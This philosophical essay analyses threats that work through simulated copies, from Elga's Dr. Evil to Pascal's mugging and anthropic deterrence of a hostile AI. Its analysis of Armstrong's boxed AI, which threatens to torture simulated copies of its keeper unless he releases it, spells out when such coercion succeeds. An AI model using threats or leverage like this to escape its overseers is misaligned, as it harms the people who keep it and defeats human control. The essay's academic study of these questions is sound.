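The condition *nT* > *C* rests on three assumptions. First, the target must think he is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 individuals, which is the part of Elga's argument that other philosophers have disputed most. Second, the threatener must be honest. Elga's Philosophy Defense Force never misleads anyone, and Armstrong asked his readers to consider a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Third, a copy must lose nothing by surrendering.

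This last assumption is reasonable if the original stands to lose money, because a copy who agrees to pay has no real money to lose. It is less reasonable if the original stands to lose something the copies also value. For example, Dave may fear that the AI will kill everyone, and a copy of him would share that fear, even though nothing the copy did could release the AI.

A causal decision theorist who cares about the outside world still surrenders if *nT* > *C*, because he reasons that surrendering does damage only if he is the original, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). But an evidential decision theorist takes his own surrender as evidence that everyone like him is surrendering. If the copies are exact, he expects his surrender to mean that the AI gets out whether he is the original or a copy, so he counts the whole of *C* against surrendering. He gives in only if *nT*/(*n* + 1)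 > *C*. With one copy, *T* has to be more than twice *C*, and even with a million copies it has to be slightly more than *C*, so the AI loses almost all of the advantage of having a million copies. One commenter similarly said that the problem comes down to whether Dave is willing to be tortured to save the world.

### What the threats require

In a hostage threat, Bob can punish the copy for what Ann does, as a kidnapper punishes a hostage for what the family does. So the copy doesn't need to have heard the threat or to closely resemble Ann.

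A threat that works through doubt needs a much more elaborate setup. The copy must be in a situation that the target can't distinguish from his own, including the threat itself. The copy's punishment should also depend on what the copy does. The Philosophy Defense Force therefore promises in its letter to torture Dup if Dup refuses. If it had promised to torture Dup whenever Dr. Evil refused, a selfish causal decision theorist who suspected that he was Dup would have had no reason to surrender, since surrendering wouldn't have protected him.

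Dr. Evil's indifference to duplicates would therefore defeat a hostage-taker who relied on his sympathy for Dup, but it doesn't help him here because the Force is relying on his concern for himself, which Dup shares. Someone who knows he is the original has no reason to fear for himself, but if he cares deeply about copies, he can still be coerced by threats to harm them. Being both indifferent to copies and certain that one is the original protects against both threats. A firm policy of refusing may do so too, if the threatener knows about it beforehand.

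Armstrong's AI might find it hard to copy Dave, because it knows him only from what he has typed. A crude copy might not notice that it differs from Dave, since it has no original to compare itself with. But Elga's argument applies only to individuals whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it gives Dave no reason to think he is equally likely to be a crude copy whose experiences differ from his.

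The AI also has to act before Dave switches it off. If he takes ten seconds to reach the switch, a copy would have to run about three billion times faster than he does to live through a thousand subjective years in that time. Some commenters suggested that the AI could instead commit to torturing the copies later, if it ever escaped by another route. That would solve the problem of speed, but Dave would have to believe that the AI would keep a pointless promise.

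### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

In Armstrong's version, a copy can save itself by agreeing to release the AI. One commenter proposed a nastier version, in which the AI says that if Dave refuses, it will create several million simulated beings, put each of them through a similar conversation, and torture them all, whether or not they agree to release it.

A selfish causal decision theorist ignores this threat. If he is one of the simulated beings, he will suffer whatever he answers, and if he is the original, nobody will torture him, so surrendering can only make things worse for him. He treats the probability that he is simulated as fixed while he compares his options. Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can you control the past?* that he treats the probability that the opaque box is full the same way in Newcomb's problem.

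For an evidential decision theorist, the probability that he is simulated depends on his answer. If he refuses, the original must have refused, because he is either the original or a simulation that the AI would not have created otherwise. There are then millions of simulated beings and one original, so he is almost certainly simulated and about to be tortured. If he surrenders, the original may have surrendered too, in which case the AI created no simulations and he is the original, safe from torture.

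Suppose he would lose 100 units of utility from torture and 20 from releasing the AI. If he refuses, he expects to lose almost exactly 100. If he surrenders, and thinks there is an even chance that the original did the same, he expects to lose half of 20 plus half of 100, or 60. He surrenders because that expected loss is smaller.

The commenter pointed out that the AI wouldn't need to scan anyone's brain. The simulated beings could be quite unlike the original, or even belong to a fictional species. Dave only needs some reason to think his answer is evidence of what the original answered. If the simulated beings have less in common with the original, that evidence is weaker, so he expects to gain less by surrendering.

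A causal decision theorist would object that this confuses avoiding torture with avoiding evidence of it. If Dave is the original, he was safe before he answered, and if he is simulated, surrendering won't save him. This is also the usual objection to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and what people think of it there will probably determine what they think of the threat. But the objection applies only if Dave is selfish. If he cares about the simulated beings, they are also hostages, and even a causal decision theorist has a reason to prevent their creation.

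### When the copies are only asserted

Dr. Evil and Dave both know that the threatener is telling the truth. Outside thought experiments, anyone can claim to have a million copies of someone on a computer, and the target has to decide whether to believe it.

Let *q* be the probability that the copies exist. Elga's principle applies only to individuals in the same possible world, so it doesn't require the target to think that a world with copies is as likely as one without them. He has to estimate *q* from ordinary evidence and then divide that probability equally among the original and the *n* copies. The chance that he is a copy is therefore *qn*/(*n* + 1), which is less than *q*.

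If *q* is 1%, a threat against one copy will make a selfish target surrender only if the punishment is more than 199 times as bad for him as surrendering. With a million copies, the punishment must still be about 99 times as bad. A liar would therefore gain very little by exaggerating the number of copies to a selfish target, and would do better to exaggerate the punishment. Some philosophers think we should give more credence to worlds that contain more observers like ourselves. If they are right, the number of copies would matter more.

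If the target cares about the copies as hostages, his expected loss has no such ceiling. It is *qnw*, which keeps growing with *n* however small *q* is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) presents a famous version of this problem, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents that many threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't make the threat negligible.

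The difficulty comes from a standard way of making Occam's razor precise, which bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the probability. A story about magic powers needs a long program, so it is very improbable. But the number 3^^^^3 can be written in a few symbols, so including it makes the program only slightly longer. The number of victims can therefore grow far faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky imagined a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability leaves a number that is, for practical purposes, just as large.

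Pascal's original wager offers an infinite reward for believing in God. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including some who reward only atheists, and that their infinite rewards cancel out. This reply is less convincing with finite numbers, because the probabilities would have to balance exactly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that paying the stranger might be as likely to kill the people as to save them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability would outweigh everything else.

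Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay. He said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He worried that, while a person would dismiss the stranger, an AI built to multiply probabilities by stakes might let the threat override all its other concerns. Another commenter pointed out that whoever named a big enough number could control anyone who gave in to such threats. That is a good reason to want a different rule, but it doesn't show which step in the calculation is wrong.

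One possible rule is to make the probability fall at least as fast as the claimed number of victims rises. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), showed a problem with this rule. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and produces a giant silhouette in the sky. Someone following the rule would still have to believe the offer was bogus, because no evidence they could ever see would overcome such a low starting probability.

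Ann could also limit how much the victims count for in total. If she never counts the suffering of simulated people, however many there are, as a loss of more than 40, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth gives her no reason to hand over five dollars. But the limit also applies when the hostages are real. If ten hostages are enough to reach it, she won't pay any more to save ten thousand.

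## Should the original believe that he may be the copy?

The condition *nT* > *C* depends on a selfish target thinking himself equally likely to be the original or any one of the *n* copies. Elga tried to prove that the target must think this. Elga's critics have found fault with the proof, but the best known of them don't claim that the target can be sure he is the original.

### The indifference principle

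Elga starts with a case without copies. O'Leary spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember having woken before, but he wouldn't remember it at 2:00 either, so he can't tell from memory which time it is. Similarly, Dr. Evil can't tell from memory whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind.

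Elga describes such doubts using centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked, so it specifies what the world is like, who one is and what time it is. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and experiences that feel the same. Elga's principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief.

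The restriction to one possible world is essential. Without it, everyone would have to think they were as likely to be a brain in a vat, fed false experiences, as an ordinary person, because both would feel the same. Elga rejects the unrestricted version as absurd. Someone with no reason to think his world contains such brains can go on ignoring them.

The answer is different if the original knows that the copies exist. Elga borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they are all running a program called "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that some of the brains are in exactly his state of mind, he can reasonably wonder whether he is one of them. If very many of them are in that state, he ought to be confident that he is.

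Some philosophers think this goes too far. Wolfgang Schwarz objected that the principle would make him very uncertain whether he has hands if there were enough deluded duplicates of him in the future. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) mentions a similar difficulty in cosmology, where some theories predict vast numbers of brains that form by chance and have experiences like ours.

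### The coin and the coma

Elga's proof uses three cases about a man called Al, who knows the procedure in advance in each case. In Duplication, researchers make a duplicate of Al while he sleeps and put it in a duplicate room. In the morning, both wake in indistinguishable states. Elga wants to show that Al should then have a credence of 1/2 that he is Al.

Toss&Duplication adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps and duplicate him whatever the result. The toss doesn't affect whether he is Al or the duplicate, so he should be exactly as confident that he is Al as in Duplication. Elga adds the coin because its probability is known, and he hopes to use it to work out how confident Al should be that he is Al.

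He makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

Equal credence follows by algebra. Let *h* be Al's credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al. By the second claim, *h* is a tenth of his total credence in being Al, so his credence in "tails and Al" is 9*h*. By the third claim, his credence in "tails and duplicate" is also 9*h*. By the first, his credences in the two tails possibilities add up to 0.9, so 18*h* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.05.

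| | He is Al | He is the duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two claims are fairly uncontroversial. Elga defends the third with another case, Coma, in which the researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before but let only one of the two wake up, leaving the other in a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the toss, so his credence in heads should remain 10%.

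Al should not conclude that he is Al just because he remembers being Al. If he reasoned that way, whoever woke up would be confident that the coin had landed heads, although it lands tails nine times in ten. Al could foresee this mistake before going to sleep.

### Is the proof circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Al learns something when he wakes. Before he slept, he knew that he was Al. He no longer knows this, but he has learned that his identity now depends on the coin toss. Any view he has about who he is should affect his view of how the coin landed.

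Suppose that Al's credence in being Al, on waking in Toss&Duplication, is *a*. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads after learning what people learn in Coma should be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is 0.5, this comes to 10%, as Elga claims. If *a* is 0.9, it comes to 50%, and if *a* is 0.99, to about 92%. Azhar and colleagues point out that the answer is 10% only when *a* is 0.5, and that this value of *a* is what Elga set out to prove. They conclude that his reasoning is circular.

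In an email to Azhar and colleagues, Elga replied that one can avoid the circle by accepting the third claim as an undefended premise, provided it is believable on its own. They agreed, but they don't find it believable on its own. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) notes that the laws of probability alone do not imply Elga's principle, so he needs some such premise.

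One argument for the premise is that if the researchers ran Coma 1,000 times, about 900 of the people who woke up would be duplicates, so someone who woke and thought heads as likely as tails would be badly calibrated. This argument doesn't depend on how to divide credence between two people who are both awake, because only one person wakes in each run. A critic can answer that the count combines Al's record with the duplicates', and that Al need not care how often duplicates are right, but Al doesn't know whether his own guess belongs to his record or theirs.

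A more serious difficulty is that a conclusion about Coma may not carry over to Toss&Duplication. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that the two cases involve different kinds of uncertainty. In Coma, being unsure who one is amounts to being unsure how a coin landed, which is ordinary uncertainty about the world. In Toss&Duplication, someone could know everything about the world, including the result of the toss, and still not know which of two waking people he is. The paper accepts that it may be natural to reason about the second case as we do about the first, but warns against drawing serious scientific conclusions from doing so.

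Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argued that Elga makes the same kind of mistake as people who get the Monty Hall problem wrong. A contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors to show that it is empty and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the host was never going to open the door with the prize. Many people see no reason to switch because they think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* draws the general lesson that when we learn a fact, we also learn that we learned this fact out of all those we might have learned. Marcoci's doctoral thesis, *Formal explorations in collective and individual rationality* (2017), extends the charge to every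 existing justification of the principle.

One way to test the charge is to ask what else Al might have learned. In Coma, whoever wakes is bound to learn that he is either Al with heads or the duplicate with tails. In Toss&Duplication, he could have learned that he is neither, because the people this description doesn't fit are also awake. Learning that it does fit him could therefore affect Al's credence differently in the two cases.

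Elga anticipated doubts about this step and answers them with a case he calls Delayed Coma. Both people wake, and five minutes later the researchers use the coin to decide which of them to put into a coma. Anyone still awake after that has new evidence. Elga argues that the length of the delay can't matter, so the right credence is the same after five minutes, after thirty seconds, and with no delay, which is Coma. Someone who rejects equal credence but accepts the 10% in Coma has to deny this. If he starts out 90% sure that he is Al, his credence in heads should be 50% after a one-second delay and 10% after none. That position is awkward but not contradictory, so Elga has a strong argument that falls short of a proof.

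### Weatherson's refusal to give a number

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks it is a mistake to give Al a precise credence about who he is. He relies on an old distinction in economics between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk: he doesn't know where the ball will land, but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is a case of uncertainty, because nobody has a comparable reason to assign it a particular probability. Weatherson classes Al's question about who he is as uncertainty.

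Weatherson uses a range of probabilities to represent uncertainty. Al can treat being the original and being the copy alike by giving each a range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. Weatherson argues that symmetry alone doesn't justify narrowing the range to exactly 1/2.

Weatherson therefore rejects Elga's verdict on Coma, and offers a parallel case. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that he has won. Given that he won, the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won the race. Before hearing the news, Jane had good reason to give the 2 a probability of 1/6, but her ignorance about the horses has now spread to the die. Weatherson thinks that Al's ignorance about who he is spreads to the coin in the same way.

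The parallel isn't exact, because the die doesn't affect the horse race, whereas in Coma the coin determines who wakes up. One could just as well say that Al should base his confidence about who he is on the coin's known 10% chance.

Weatherson also shows that the principle causes trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. Each of them, including Morgan, has an invisible serial number on her left leg. On her right leg is the number of times Dr. Evil has wiped her memory, which he will go on doing forever. If Morgan supposes that the number on her left leg has some particular value, the principle makes her certain that the number on her right leg is larger, because infinitely many numbers are larger than that value and only finitely many are not. If she starts with her right leg, the same reasoning makes her certain that the number on her left leg is at least as large. She can avoid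 the contradiction only by giving up the plausible rule that if a claim has the same probability whatever a number turns out to be, it has that probability outright.

Weatherson calls this persuasive evidence against the principle rather than a refutation. The objection matters little to a blackmailer because his computer can run only finitely many copies. In another of Weatherson's cases, the mere possibility of an endless series of duplicates causes similar trouble, but a target could reasonably rule out that possibility too. Azhar and colleagues report that the philosopher Darren Bradley defended the principle against Weatherson in a 2007 doctoral thesis and a 2011 paper.

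### What the threat needs

The threat can work even if the target thinks he is probably the original. His expected loss is *pT* from refusing and (1 − *p*)*C* from surrendering, where *p* is his credence in being a copy, *T* is how bad the punishment would be for a copy, and *C* is how bad surrendering would be for the original. He surrenders if *T* is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *C*. At a credence of 20%, the punishment must be more than 4 times as bad as surrendering, at 10% more than 9 times, and at 1% more than 99 times. Torture could easily meet the first two conditions, and perhaps the third. Azhar and colleagues still think Dr. Evil ought to surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans.

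The answer is less definite with Weatherson's ranges. If the target's credence in being the only copy ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, surrendering is better throughout the range when *T* is more than 4*C*, and refusing is better throughout when *T* is less than a quarter of *C*. Between those limits he needs another rule, and a cautious one is to choose the act whose worst expected loss is smaller. The worst expected loss is 0.8*C* for surrendering and 0.8*T* for refusing, so he surrenders if *T* > *C*, as he would with a credence of 1/2.

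The critics' arguments are a bigger problem for threats that rely on large numbers of copies. Bob's plan to get 1,000 from Ann by threatening to slap 101 copies of her works only if she is more than 99% confident that she is a copy. If her confidence stays at 50% however many copies there are, the plan fails.

### When the copies may not exist

Elga's principle applies only within one possible world, so it doesn't settle what the target should believe if he suspects a bluff. The same gap appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. All three possible awakenings feel the same to her. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* stresses that the principle makes the two tails awakenings equally likely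 but doesn't justify giving all three a credence of 1/3.

There are two rival assumptions about how to assign probabilities in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers in their world, and a world is not more probable just because it has more observers. Under the self-indication assumption, a world is more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it that one might be. On waking, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 under self-sampling, at least if only her own awakenings count, and 1/3 under self-indication.

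Suppose Dave's ordinary evidence leads him to assign probability *s* to the AI running *n* copies of him. Under self-sampling, *s* stays the same and his credence in being a copy is *sn*/(*n* + 1), as worked out earlier. Under self-indication, he multiplies each world's probability by the number of people in it that he might be. The world with copies gets a weight of *s*(*n* + 1) and the world without them gets 1 − *s*, for a total of *sn* + 1. The copies account for *sn* of that total, so his credence in being one of them is *sn*/(*sn* + 1).

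The table shows the results when *s* is one in a thousand, along with how bad the punishment must be before he surrenders.

| Copies claimed | Self-sampling: credence in being a copy | Punishment needed | Self-indication: credence in being a copy | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1,999 × *C* | 0.1% | 1,000 × *C* |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 × *C* | 50% | *C* |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 999 × *C* | 99.9% | *C*/1,000 |

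A bluffer who faces a self-sampling target would do better to offer evidence that the copies exist, for example by letting the target inspect the bluffer's computer, than to claim more copies. A self-indicating target surrenders if *snT* > *C*, so claiming ten times as many copies makes the threat ten times as effective, unless the target believes it correspondingly less. If torture is exactly as bad for Dave as surrendering, and the claim is a million copies, a self-sampling Dave gives in only if he thinks more than half of such threats are honest, while a self-indicating Dave gives in if he thinks more than one in a million are.

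Such a target would attract liars, because they can make the threat without using the computing power needed to run a million copies. As more liars threatened him, the share of honest threats would fall, and he could refuse once it was below *C*/(*nT*).

The low figures for self-sampling depend on whom Dave counts as someone he might have been. Suppose 1,000 AIs have each threatened their keepers, and only one is honest and running a million copies. Copies then make up 99.9% of the people hearing such a threat. If Dave counts all these people, self-sampling also makes him 99.9% confident that he is a copy. If he counts only people in exactly his own state of mind, the figure returns to 0.1%.

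All these ways of reasoning have strange consequences. Under self-indication, Dave becomes almost certain that the AI is telling the truth without learning anything about its computer. Under self-sampling with a wide group, Ann could buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and resolve to make a trillion copies of herself if it loses. She would then be confident of winning, because otherwise she would be very unlikely to find herself the first of so many Anns. With a narrow group, she can't learn from experiments in a very large universe, where someone somewhere will see any given result by chance. Bostrom's *The Epistemological Mystique of Self-Locating Belief* examines three models for reasoning about one's own location and finds that each leads to paradox. Until someone settles the matter, a threatener can't know how a stranger will respond to a claim about a million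 copies.

### How exact must the copy be?

Under Elga's definition, a copy on a computer is similar to Dave if its apparent memories and experiences match his, even if it differs from him in every physical respect.

Some philosophers would deny that a copy can have the same experiences as the original. Weatherson cites John Campbell's view that two people in duplicate prison cells, looking at duplicate coffee cups, have different experiences because they are looking at different cups. On this view, Dr. Evil and Dup are not in similar predicaments, and Elga's principle is true but useless. But this doesn't help Dr. Evil much, because he still can't tell which cup is in front of him.

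Small differences between copies cause another problem. Weatherson imagines that Dr. Evil has duplicated a student called Dakota 999 times and put each of the thousand Dakotas in a colored cell. Each cell's color is indistinguishable from the next one's, but together the colors run full circle from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. If Dakota should think she is equally likely to be in either of any two neighboring cells, then she should think she is equally likely to be in any of the thousand, even though she can see that her walls are green and not red.

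Weatherson offers Elga two ways to avoid this problem. Elga could deny that different colors are ever truly indistinguishable, or he could call two predicaments similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. Neighboring cells don't meet that condition. Either way, the principle would cover only perfect matches. But Dakota still can't tell her own cell from the next one, so it would be odd for her to ignore the Dakota there. Her credence should presumably fall gradually as the cells get less like hers, though the principle doesn't determine how fast. So a flaw in a copy matters little to a blackmailer if the target couldn't detect it.

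Armstrong's boxed AI would struggle to get near that standard from a short typed conversation. It might learn enough to identify Dave, since 33 yes-or-no answers can in principle single out one person among eight billion, but reproducing his memories is much harder. Suppose Dave thinks of ten facts he has never told anyone, and each has ten possible versions that are equally likely as far as the AI knows. That makes ten billion combinations. If the AI made five million copies with a different guess in each, the chance that any of them had all ten facts right would be one in 2,000. With twenty facts, the chance would be one in 20 trillion.

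The AI could reply that Dave's private memories don't prove he is the original, because a badly made copy would trust its own memories just as much. If Dave counts everyone who hears such a threat as someone he might be, that includes invented keepers with invented pasts.

But if Dave's past may be invented, everything he remembers about the AI may be invented too, including its honesty and its ability to run copies of anyone. Elga avoids this problem by assuming that the Philosophy Defense Force can duplicate memories but can't make them up. Dup's memories of Dr. Evil's life are then accurate, so Dr. Evil can rely on what he remembers about the Force even if he is Dup. An invented keeper has no such memories to rely on, so the more likely Dave thinks it is that he is one, the less reason he has to believe the threat. Ann can't use this defense if Bob has a complete scan of her brain, because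 the copy's memories of Bob and his computer would be as accurate as her own.

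## Answering copies with more copies

Even if Ann can't rule out being one of Bob's copies, she can give herself a reason to fear paying him. Before the threat arrives, she makes copies of her own and sets a machine to punish any that pay. Elga noticed that Dr. Evil could do the same by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. When the letter came, he would think he was probably one of those brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could forestall this by making thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, but Dr. Evil could make millions. Elga called this a "brain race", a term he credited to Stephanie Lewis, and was uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on one.

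A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about his brains in vats only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also believe that he isn't one of them. Elga replied that the memory can be accurate even if Dr. Evil is one of the brains, just as Dup's memories are.

### Who wins the race

Suppose Bob runs *N* copies of Ann and punishes those that refuse, while Ann's machine runs *M* copies and punishes those that pay. Each punishment is as bad as a loss of *T*, and paying costs the original *C*. If Ann is selfish and thinks she is equally likely to be any of the *N* + *M* + 1 individuals, her expected loss is (*C* + *MT*)/(*N* + *M* + 1) from paying and *NT*/(*N* + *M* + 1) from refusing. She pays if *NT* > *C* + *MT*, which is the same as

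*N* − *M* > *C*/*T*.

With no defensive copies, this is the same as the earlier condition for a threat against copies. When there are defensive copies, only the difference in number between the two groups matters, so a million threatened copies and 999,950 defensive ones put no more pressure on Ann than 50 threatened copies and no defensive ones.

In the earlier example, Bob wants 1,000 and a slap is as bad for Ann as losing 10, so *C*/*T* is 100. Bob needs at least 101 more copies than Ann, so she starts with an advantage. Suppose Bob has cheaper computers, so a copy costs him 1 to run and costs Ann 2. The table shows what happens if they spend equal amounts.

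| Each side spends | Bob's copies | Ann's copies | Difference | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | Refuses |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | Refuses |
| 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 | Pays |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Pays |

If copies cost both sides the same, the difference stays at zero and Ann always refuses. If Bob's computers are cheaper, he overcomes her head start only once both sides spend enough.

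Ann could also try to make winning too expensive for Bob. He gains nothing by spending more than 1,000 to win 1,000, so if she visibly makes 900 copies first, he would need 1,001 and should give up. Her copies would cost 900 at 1 each, slightly less than paying him, but at 2 each they would cost 1,800 and she would do better to pay. If they take turns adding copies, they may together spend far more than the 1,000 at stake. Once Bob has spent 900, he can't get it back, so spending another 200 makes sense if it will win him the 1,000.

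If the copies are exact and all choose alike, the race also guarantees that some of them get slapped. If they all refuse, Bob slaps his *N* copies, and if they all pay, Ann's machine slaps her *M* copies. Without her defence, none would be slapped if they all paid. This doesn't bother Dr. Evil, but if Ann cares about her copies, she has put more of them in danger.

An evidential decision theorist, who counts the whole of *C* against surrendering, is again harder to coerce. He surrenders only if (*N* − *M*)*T*/(*N* + *M* + 1) > *C*. If the attacker has twice as many copies as the defender, the punishment must be more than three times as bad as surrendering to make him give in, however many copies each side has.

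### Defensive simulations

One commenter on Armstrong's boxed AI suggested "defensive simulations", which would reward copies for refusing to release the AI instead of punishing them for surrendering. The AI's computer is only about a metre across, which limits how many copies it can run. Dave promises that if he ever succeeds in building a superintelligent AI, he will have it settle the reachable universe and use a large part of a galaxy's resources to simulate him in his present situation. Each copy that refuses will get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life.

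If *M* such copies each gain *R* by refusing, Dave surrenders only if *NT* − *MR* > *C*. The promise therefore works badly for someone who thinks torture is much worse than bliss is good, as the commenter conceded. If the torture is 1,000 times as bad for Dave as the reward is good, he needs about a billion rewarded copies to offset a million copies in the box.

A more serious problem is that Dave doesn't have a galaxy, whereas the boxed AI already has its computer. His copies will exist only if someone builds a superintelligence that does what he asks, he then keeps his promise, and his present state of mind can be reconstructed.

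Suppose Dave thinks there is a 10% chance of all this. Under the self-sampling assumption, his credence in being a rewarded copy is at most 10%, even if he promises to make infinitely many, and he remains about 90% confident that he is one of the AI's million. Under the self-indication assumption, a billion copies with a 10% chance of existing count as 100 million, so he is about 99% confident that he is one of the rewarded copies. The defence might therefore reassure him if he accepts the self-indication assumption, but it does little under the self-sampling assumption.

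### Deterring an AI with later simulations

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that people could use the same kind of promise against a hostile AI. He imagined that by 2040 people would either have built a friendly AI or lost control of a rogue one. In his scenario, the rogue AI's only goal is to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computers to do so, which would kill everyone.

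Nelson would publicly promise that, if the friendly AI came first, he would later have it create a copy of the rogue AI with the same goals and observations. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it held back. A real rogue AI that had read this promise on the internet couldn't be sure whether it was in 2040 or in a simulation run in 2050, so it might hold back.

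How much a simulated result is worth to an AI depends on its goal. A calculation completed inside a simulation is still complete, but simulated paperclips may be worth nothing to an AI whose goal is to make real ones.

Nelson later listed the plan's weaknesses in a blog post, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). On the same blog, he suggested a looser commitment called the Open Promise. People would agree to ask a future AI which promise it would have been most useful for them to have made, and then act as if they had made it. They would not have to use more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources or do anything they considered blatantly unethical.

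Bostrom discussed the general idea in *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might act as it believes the simulators want, even if there are no simulators. *Message to Any Future AI* takes Nelson's idea further by telling the AI that it is probably in a test of its benevolence with an unknown number of nested simulations. If the AI believes this, it can't conclude that it has reached the real world just because it got out of one simulation.

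### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a reward in the real universe instead. If humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares human aims, its descendants could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. If a hostile AI took over one of these simulated worlds, spared the people, and permanently committed itself to leaving them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the descendants would give it ten real planets. If it harmed the people, it would get at most a computer to run on. Matolcsi rejects torture as a punishment and wants even an uncooperative AI to be glad it was created.

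The AI must make its commitment before it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. A real AI that accepts the offer will then remain bound by its commitment after it discovers that nobody will reward it.

Let *q* be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations and that the simulators will keep their promise. Let *R* be the reward for sparing humanity there, and *L* what the AI would lose by sparing humanity in the real world. If it maximizes its expected payoff and ignores the smaller costs of complying inside a simulation, it complies if

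*qR* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

In Matolcsi's example, *R* is ten planets and *L* is one, so the AI complies if *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that only wants to survive, or to finish some limited task, loses very little by giving up a planet, so a much smaller *q* would be enough.

In one way, this is harder to arrange than the threat against Dr. Evil. He and Dup live in the same world, but the real rogue AI and the simulated ones don't, because if the AI is real, humanity has lost and will never run the simulations. Elga's principle therefore doesn't settle *q*, which depends on whether the AI uses self-indication or self-sampling.

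Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of success and would then run 1,000 simulations. A self-indicating AI gives the simulated AIs a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the real one a weight of 0.99. Its *q* is about 91%, so it complies. A self-sampling AI's *q* stays at 1% however many simulations humanity would run, so it complies only for a reward of more than 99 planets. If the universe is large enough to contain both civilizations that succeed and civilizations that fail, all these AIs belong to one world, and even a self-sampling AI can count them together.

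For the self-indicating AI, the condition is equivalent to *pSR* > (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is humanity's chance of success and *S* is the number of simulations. The number of simulations matters only through the total payment, *SR*, so a thousand simulations that pay ten planets each are no better than one that pays 10,000. Nate Soares, an AI researcher and one of the plan's main critics, similarly argued that the number of simulations doesn't matter. He saw the plan as a trade between humans in the worlds where humans win and AIs in the worlds where humans lose.

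Matolcsi largely agrees about AIs that follow an updateless theory, but wants to run many simulations anyway in case the AI reasons in a less sophisticated way. That could backfire if the AI is self-sampling and considers only one possible world at a time. One simulation that gives the AI 10,000 planets would then persuade it, but a thousand that give it ten each would not.

A successful civilization may also have to offer the AI much more than one planet, because sparing the Earth could delay the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so the civilization could still offer more than the AI would lose, but it would have to offer galaxies.

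### How often does humanity win?

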